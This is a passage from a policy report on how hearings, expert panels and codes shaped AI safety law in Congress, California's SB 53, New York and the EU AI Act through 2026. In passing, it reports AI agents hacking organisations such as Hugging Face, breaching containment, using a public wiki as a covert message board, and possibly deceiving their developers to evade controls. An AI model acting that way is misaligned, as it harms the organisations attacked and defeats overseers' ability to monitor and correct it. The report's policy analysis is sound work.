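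A defender of the closed-door format told Fortune that the senators who attended were trying to learn and that nobody was seeking a partisan moment on television. That is an advantage, but there is no public transcript of the discussions, so outsiders cannot trace how the attending senators' views changed, as they can with Blumenthal, who changed his mind between his statements in May and July 2023.

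### The roadmap and the House task force

Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024. The four senators recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and asked Senate committees to write legislation on subjects such as elections, privacy and high-risk uses. They did not propose a licensing agency. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* had described their aim as educating members in the hope of guiding later legislation. The roadmap was consistent with that aim, since it left most of the difficult decisions to others.

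In 2025 the Trump administration cut the workforce of federal research agencies by tens of thousands and ended thousands of research grants, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

A House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its report in December 2024. It made 89 recommendations, but its general advice was to proceed in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. This was closer to what Montgomery had asked for than to what Altman had. It was also close to what would happen if Congress did nothing, so the absence of a new regulator is poor evidence that members followed the advice.

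The most important AI law that Congress did pass is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not address research funding or frontier models. One of its two lead sponsors, Amy Klobuchar, had attended both of the 2023 hearings, where she and others raised the problem of AI impersonation. But campaigning by young victims and support from the president's wife explain the law's passage better than testimony from two years earlier.

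### The vote on state laws

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the ban, had attended both 2023 hearings, as had Blumenthal and Hawley. Their attendance is weak evidence that the hearings convinced senators of the need to regulate AI, because Blackburn had other reasons to oppose the ban. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long worked on children's safety online. State officials of both parties had also lobbied against the ban. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, after which even Cruz voted to remove the ban.

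The margin makes the vote a poor test of whether attending hearings and forums influenced senators, since those who had attended voted the same way as those who had stayed away. Voting to leave the states alone also did not commit anyone to a federal law.

### Three advisory boards

Presidents also took advice from boards of outside experts. The Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Its 22 members included Altman, Amodei, the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The board's main product was a voluntary framework, developed with the department and published that November, on how cloud providers, AI developers and operators of services such as power and water should divide responsibility for safety. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory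 committees, including this board's. Companies could still use the framework, but the board had no members left to revise it or check whether companies had used it.

The National AI Advisory Committee was formed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to advise the president and the office that coordinates federal AI policy. Montgomery was a member when she testified. In its first report, in May 2023, the committee urged companies and agencies to adopt NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. President Biden's executive order that October drew on the same framework, but NIST had already published it in January with wide support, so the White House had little need for the committee to point it out.

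In 2025 the administration closed more than 100 advisory panels after a February order, according to a Scientific American analysis, including 14 of the 52 at the National Science Foundation. A White House spokesman called the panels redundant and said they had done little to inform policy. The analysis names neither of the AI boards, so it does not show what happened to the national committee.

President Trump does have one active panel of this kind. He named the first members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). On 15 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and asked the council for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects:

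- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and research with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. By early December the council had not published its report, but the task force had already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The report may still affect what those auditors look for, but it is too late to influence whether companies need them.

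### After the incidents of 2026

AI agents' attacks on real computer systems gave Congress a new reason to hold hearings. On 1 September the House Intelligence Committee warned in a report that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001 (International Business Times, *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026).

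This alarm did not produce agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies. According to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

The most significant hearing on AI safety took place on 30 September, before a homeland security subcommittee that Hawley chaired. In 2023 half the witnesses had spoken for companies. In 2026 the main witnesses came from outside the developers:

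- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, wanted companies to disclose incident logs to third parties, along with how much computing power they spent on controlling AI compared with improving it.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as employees throughout a model's development.
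- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that victims of an AI agent's cyberattack should be able to sue its developer, and that developers should be strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries. Strict liability means that a victim need not prove carelessness.

The senators' questions were also narrower than in 2023, when Durbin asked whether AI was fundamentally different from earlier technology. Three years later, members asked who should pay, or go to prison, when an agent hacks a real organisation. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm called the Hugging Face attack "a concrete example" of what many people had long expected. Kokotajlo (2026) used the attack to illustrate scale in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, saying that about a thousand agents took part and that a company that automated its research would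 have swarms hundreds of times larger. He put the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced plans at about the same time for the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking offences. The incidents clearly influenced this bill, which addresses exactly what the agents had done. The testimony is less likely to have influenced it, because the senators announced their plans within about a day of the hearing and must have been working on them before then.

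### The bills of December 2026

In early December members of Congress published two stronger proposals, and a third was already under revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
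|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Schiff's bill revives Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. The SAFE draft resembles the September testimony in three ways. It would put evaluators inside companies, as Hobbhahn suggested, though they would work for the government. It would let the regulator restrain the growth of AI capabilities, which was Kokotajlo's main concern, and it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The hearing may have contributed to these provisions, but the drafters sat in the House while the witnesses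 spoke to a Senate subcommittee, and companies, researchers and foreign governments were discussing similar ideas that autumn.

The draft is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised version. Even if Congress passed the SAFE draft, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

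Any bill that has not become law will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will control that Congress and want action on AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). They would still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republicans to override his veto. Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of members formed a caucus on AI safety legislation in November.

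### Publicity or education

Three and a half years of hearings have not produced a law on frontier models. Some have involved showmanship, from Blumenthal's cloned voice to the angry sessions of early December 2026 with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips smuggled to China. But Congress can investigate a company without passing a law, and a hostile hearing is more useful for that than for drafting safety rules. In Nvidia's case, senators had begun talks on subpoenas for its board, and the commerce secretary was due to testify on 17 December.

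Hearings did educate a small group of members. Blumenthal began to support licensing between two hearings, Hawley worked on AI for three years and through several bills, and Obernolte went from leading a task force that recommended small steps to helping lead a frontier AI bill. These members matter because they write the texts their colleagues turn to in a crisis. But this kind of evidence is weak, since models became far more capable in the meantime and Obernolte might have changed his mind without any task force.

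The incidents seem to have influenced other members more than the hearings did. Witnesses described loss of control to the Senate in July 2023, but the roadmap and the task force's main recommendations barely mentioned it. The subject became prominent again after agents attacked real organisations. Some senators already had proposals ready because of the earlier testimony, but in mid-September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on meaningful safeguards.

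## California's expert working group and the law that followed

In September 2025, while Congress was still holding hearings, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law aimed specifically at frontier models. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill by the senator who wrote SB 53 and asked three scholars to study the subject. The effect of their report is easier to trace than most, because the legislature dated every amendment and its staff noted which passages of the report many of them were based on.

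### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. A new state board would have overseen these rules.

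Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, but he wanted rules based on evidence and science. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

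When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that the state would convene experts to help develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Her opposition to the bill made any support for regulation from the group more persuasive.

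### The draft, the comments and the final report

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. It suggested independent evaluation of advanced models, rules to protect whistleblowers, and perhaps a system for telling the government when a company develops AI with dangerous capabilities. CalMatters (2025) reported that the draft had supporters on both sides of the earlier fight. A lobbyist for technology companies praised the group for surveying existing law, so that new rules would not duplicate it. Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose organisation had sponsored bills to protect voters from AI, complained that the group mostly urged California to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified in the US Senate the following year, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals.

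Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency, which it considered an inexpensive and effective way to gather evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, cited an index of how much developers disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) discussed liability and insurance. Other commenters warned that AI auditing was immature because it had no agreed standards and outside evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

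*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in final form on 17 June, set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. Its approach, which it called "trust but verify", was that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check. It drew on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products' harms, and of energy companies, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change.

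The working group also answered Newsom's demand for evidence. It argued that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It added that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since its own draft, with much of it coming from the developers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

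The group advised that a reporting system should start with a narrow set of harms, because too many reports would hide the important ones. Thresholds for who must obey a law could be based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities or its impact on the public. The group wanted the choice to match the law's purpose, and cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential model.

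### From a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 27 February | He amends it; the text is mostly about whistleblowers |
| 18 March | The working group publishes its draft |
| 27 March, 23 May | The Senate amends the bill, still without general disclosure rules |
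| 28 May | The Senate passes it 37–0 |
| 17 June | The working group publishes its final report |
| 8 July | Wiener adds published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
| 17 July | The Assembly adds faster reports of imminent dangers, a revenue threshold and audits from 2030 |
| 2 and 5 September | The Assembly removes the audits and narrows the bill |
| 12 and 13 September | The Assembly passes it 59–7 and the Senate agrees 29–8 |
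| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The July additions followed the report closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the passages they were based on. The analysts defended the audits at length, comparing developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The audit requirement would not take effect until 2030, so that an auditing industry could develop first.

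The September amendments moved the bill away from the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis for 11 September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the annual revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. However, they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk to include risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, instead of more than 100.

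### What the legislature kept

| The group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish how they manage risk | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Adopted |
| Developers must report incidents; users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Adopted, but for fewer kinds of incident than in July |
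| Protect whistleblowers who report risks as well as illegal acts | Covers employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors | Weakened |
| Have independent outsiders assess risks, and protect them legally | Developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | Left out, apart from disclosure |
| Fit thresholds to the law's purpose and keep them adaptable | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue; a state department recommends updates each year | Weakened |

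The law requires a developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risks and then do what it promised, but it sets no safety standard, so the promise can be modest. Developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. The loss of protection for contractors also affects outside testing, because many of the people who test a model for a company are not its employees.

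GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the legislature copied some of the report's language into the law. One of the law's opening findings repeats the report's fourth principle almost word for word. The report's sixth principle named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency. The law includes the same sentence but omits "third-party evaluations", so this means of verifying companies' claims remained voluntary.

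### Who deserves the credit

Governor Newsom and Senator Wiener both credited the group. The new law "builds on recommendations" from its report, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In the same announcement, Wiener thanked Newsom for "his leadership in convening" the group. Both men had political reasons to credit it. Newsom needed to explain why he was signing a bill by a senator whose earlier bill he had vetoed, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature.

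Parts of SB 53 predate the group's report and cannot be credited to it. The whistleblower rules were in the bill before the group published its draft, and SB 1047 had contained similar ones. CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, also came from SB 1047. Wiener had already proposed safety protocols and outside audits in 2024, and MultiState was surprised at how closely the group's principles resembled the vetoed bill. But the general disclosure and reporting rules entered SB 53 three weeks after the final report, and Wiener had said in March that he was considering which of the recommendations to include. The report probably influenced the timing and form of Wiener's revived proposals more than their substance.

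Company preferences explain much of what the law leaves out. Wiener promised "No liability" when he announced the July amendments, which removed the main objection to SB 1047. In a letter of support, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said that it and many other developers already followed such practices. In July, the committee's analysts credited Anthropic with the $100 million revenue threshold, although the experts had advised against thresholds of that type. The trade associations that still opposed the bill in September quoted the experts' warning about such thresholds in their letter. Supporters and opponents both evidently thought that agreeing with the experts would help their case.

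Newsom's veto message explains less about SB 53 than it first appears to. He had asked for safety protocols and evidence, and he got both. He had also asked for "severe consequences for bad actors", but the law he signed has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. His main complaint in 2024 was that SB 1047 covered only large models, yet SB 53 also uses the amount of computing to define which models it covers, and it places its heaviest duties on the richest companies. The message made clear that he would sign something, but nobody could have predicted these terms from it.

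The group's advice therefore shaped part of the law, most clearly its combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. Its larger contribution was probably political. The governor had chosen the panel, and one of its leaders was a critic of SB 1047, so its finding that the dangers were serious enough to regulate made it easier for him to sign the law. Legislators and companies decided how strict the law would be.

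### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so counting published frameworks would overstate the law's effect. The law made it possible to fine a large developer for breaking its own rules. The risk of a fine may have influenced OpenAI's decision to postpone its Astra model under its safety framework in August 2026, but a $1 million fine is small for such a company, and it had stronger reasons to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

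The public could learn little about incidents during 2026, because companies report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The office's first summary of the reports, with companies' names removed, is due on 1 January 2027. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too, whereas the July version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments.

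Only the attorney general can seek the fines. In 2025 the state's justice department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its part of the work, and said it could not start without extra money, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Those estimates included reviewing incident reports, which legislators later assigned to the emergency office. Companies could break the law without being fined, because investigators would need to know what happened inside a company to show that it had ignored its own framework.

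Late amendments to SB 53 may have meant that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-known case of loss of control so far. The law was passed partly to alert the state to such cases. Most people would call the attack a loss of control, but SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version also covered damage to money or property, so it would more plausibly have applied. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, but that rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

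### New York and Washington

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53, and at first the New York bill influenced California's. California's analysts cited New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents when they proposed the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. The New York bill was also tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

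Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept the 72-hour deadline but accepted far lower penalties. SB 53 therefore had considerable influence on the final version, and the Californian experts had some influence through SB 53, though industry pressure for uniform rules probably also contributed.

Newsom had wanted other states to follow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement presented the law as a model "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". When his office released the experts' report in June 2025, it also attacked President Trump's budget bill, which then included a ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban two weeks later. If the ban had passed, California could hardly have enforced SB 53.

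Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from going further than California. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept a federal standard in place of California's reporting requirements if the federal standard is at least as strict. None of the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would override stricter state laws.

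## The European Union's expert-written code and scientific panel

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, with broad duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and then asked independent experts to write a code of practice on how to meet those duties. In California, the experts reported before the legislature wrote the law. A company can follow the EU code to show that it is obeying the Act, so the experts who wrote it came closer to writing law than the advisers in London, Washington or Sacramento did.

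### The Act and the code

EU legislators first meant to regulate only the uses of AI. After ChatGPT's release they decided to cover the underlying models too, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* The duties for models are in two articles:

- Article 53 applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
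- Article 55 applies only to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The Act does not specify which tests a provider should run or how low a risk must be. The code supplies much of this detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

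During the drafting, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the Commission could impose common rules itself if the experts did not finish by 2 August 2025 or produced an inadequate text. This gave companies a reason to take part even if they disliked the idea of a code. The duties took effect on 2 August, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the delay gave providers time to work with the AI Office.

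### Four working groups and three drafts

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other businesses, universities and civil society. The European Commission reported that the office had already received almost 430 submissions to a consultation. Four working groups then discussed the text. The AI Office chose their chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. One was Yoshua Bengio, who also leads an international scientific report on AI safety. The chairs were responsible for combining the participants' comments and writing each new draft.

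The first draft appeared in November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission. The second followed in December and the third in March 2025. The chairs were supposed to finish that spring, but the final code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the few companies whose models may pose systemic risks.

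The most contested change in the safety chapter concerned which risks providers must assess. The third draft required them to assess a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It put discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights in an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", so providers could choose not to assess them.

Civil society groups objected strongly. In a joint letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) and other organisations warned that the list of risks would also weaken other parts of the code, because outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, and the company could refuse to tell businesses using its model about the rest. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that a model can threaten rights through the scale of its use, not only through new abilities.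 CAIDP, an AI policy centre that had taken part in three of the working groups, made a similar complaint, and the list was one of the two main points in the consumer federation BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

The chairs partly gave way to the critics. The final chapter keeps a short compulsory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. But providers must now also consider wider categories, including fundamental rights, and identify any other systemic risks their models pose, although each company still judges whether it has found any. The change came after the critics objected and went in the direction they had asked for, so they probably influenced it.

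### Who signed

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the first signatories in August 2025. The Commission's later list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed but said it still worried about how EU rules would affect innovation. None of the Chinese developers whose models the US institute tested is on the Commission's list.

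Companies may have signed the code for reasons other than agreement with the experts. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government complained that the Commission was forcing American firms to sign.

It is difficult to tell whether the code changed the signatories' safety frameworks. Several of the largest signatories had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, and California has required frameworks since January 2026. Under the code, companies give the full versions to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with earlier practice.

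There is slightly more evidence about incident reports. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report about this, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article on the threat of recalls (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such reports "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what a company would do next. The report can be credited only partly to the code, because Article 55 would have required OpenAI to report serious incidents even if it had not signed the code.

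### Two complaints about the drafting

Civil society groups said that the companies had privileged access to the experts. The companies attended the plenary with everyone else and also met the chairs in separate workshops during each round. The European Commission justified the workshops by calling the companies "the main addressees of the Code". It promised all participants minutes of the workshops, but these were only high-level summaries, and the Chatham House rule forbade attributing remarks to a speaker. Other participants could therefore learn what the companies and the chairs had discussed, but not which company had asked for a change.

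The chairs also planned meetings with civil society. BEUC was grateful for a workshop on 24 March 2025, but it came after the third draft, by which point BEUC did not expect large changes to the text.

Companies also had leverage outside the workshops because they could refuse to sign the code. Slaughter and May noted in its comments on the third draft that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. A voluntary code without the leading developers would have been a failure for the Commission. Consumer groups had no comparable leverage. The third draft's weaker rules on fundamental rights and transparency are consistent with this pressure but do not prove that it caused the changes, because the chairs had also received hundreds of other comments. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) shows that companies wanted different things. The firm worried that weaker transparency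 rules would hurt smaller organisations, and it disliked two of the risk categories that the draft had kept.

Meta and other companies made nearly the opposite complaint, that the code goes beyond the Act. Any code that explains a general duty will add details that the statute lacks, so it matters whether those details follow from the duty. The critics have a point about the rule on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and try to make them fail, but it does not require them to use outsiders. The code turned this one possible method into an expectation by making independent evaluation the normal practice. A company can do without it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. California's legislators faced a similar choice two months later and removed compulsory audits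 from SB 53.

Elsewhere, the experts asked for less than the Act might support. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, yet the third draft made assessing those risks optional. The evidence fits the complaint about companies' access better than the complaint about overreach, which holds for only some provisions. But access did not let the companies dictate the outcome. The final text still includes outside evaluators, and the wider search for risks returned after the third draft.

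### The scientific panel and its alerts

The code's chairs finished their work in 2025. Since 1 June 2026 the AI Office has had a standing scientific panel of experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that 60 members had been appointed for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The members serve in a personal capacity. Most work in universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The European Commission selected them for expertise and geographic balance, with at most three people of any one nationality, and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. Members declare their interests and promise confidentiality. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The other members include Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who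 heads the testing organisation Apollo Research. Experts like Hobbhahn know how companies test their models, but they may also gain business if the AI Office asks for more outside testing, so their declarations of interest are important.

The panel advises on how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as posing a systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) stresses that it can also alert the AI Office to such risks. The Act calls this a "qualified alert", and it works in three steps:

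1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office an alert that sets out the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board and may then use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but the panel can send one without being asked, which most advisory bodies cannot do with any legal effect.

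The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far. Neither the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, nor its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions one, though an alert could be confidential. The panel had little need for one that autumn because the AI Office and the public already knew about the most serious incidents. An alert would be more useful for a danger that outside researchers noticed before the company or the Commission did.

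The panel has also already influenced the AI Office's requests to companies. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Afterwards it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. This is a small but clear case of instrumental use, since the experts' advice went directly into a legal request. However, this account comes from the Commission itself, which may well have asked some of these questions anyway.

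### Four powers, one of them in use

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act shortly before, through a package known as the AI Omnibus. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for model providers or the powers to enforce them.

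| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 providers; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

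A request for information is the mildest of these powers, but the Commission can fine a company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Before it orders a company to act, it normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. The British MPs wanted powers like these. The EU's fines are far larger than California's.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the questions covered copyright and transparency, and that companies whose models may pose systemic risks received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead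 scientific adviser to support testing. Before August, Mätzler had found the AI Office's supervision very cooperative.

Most of the August requests went to companies that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission had been talking to those two about their agents' attacks on other organisations since at least 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

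Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked for more information, including on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The law added the AI Office's power to make formal requests.

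### Whether the Act covers escaped models

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in the article said the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the Commission has no power over the kind of incident that worried it most in 2026.

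There is also a good argument that the exemption does not cover an escape. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into other companies is acting in the real world, even if its developer never intended this. A company could reply that an accident is not a test. But an escape may also reveal a danger in models the company already sells, and the company clearly has a duty to reduce that danger. The Commission has only asked questions so far, so it has not had to settle the matter. If it fined a company over an escape, it would probably have to defend its reading in court.

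### Testing with 36 people

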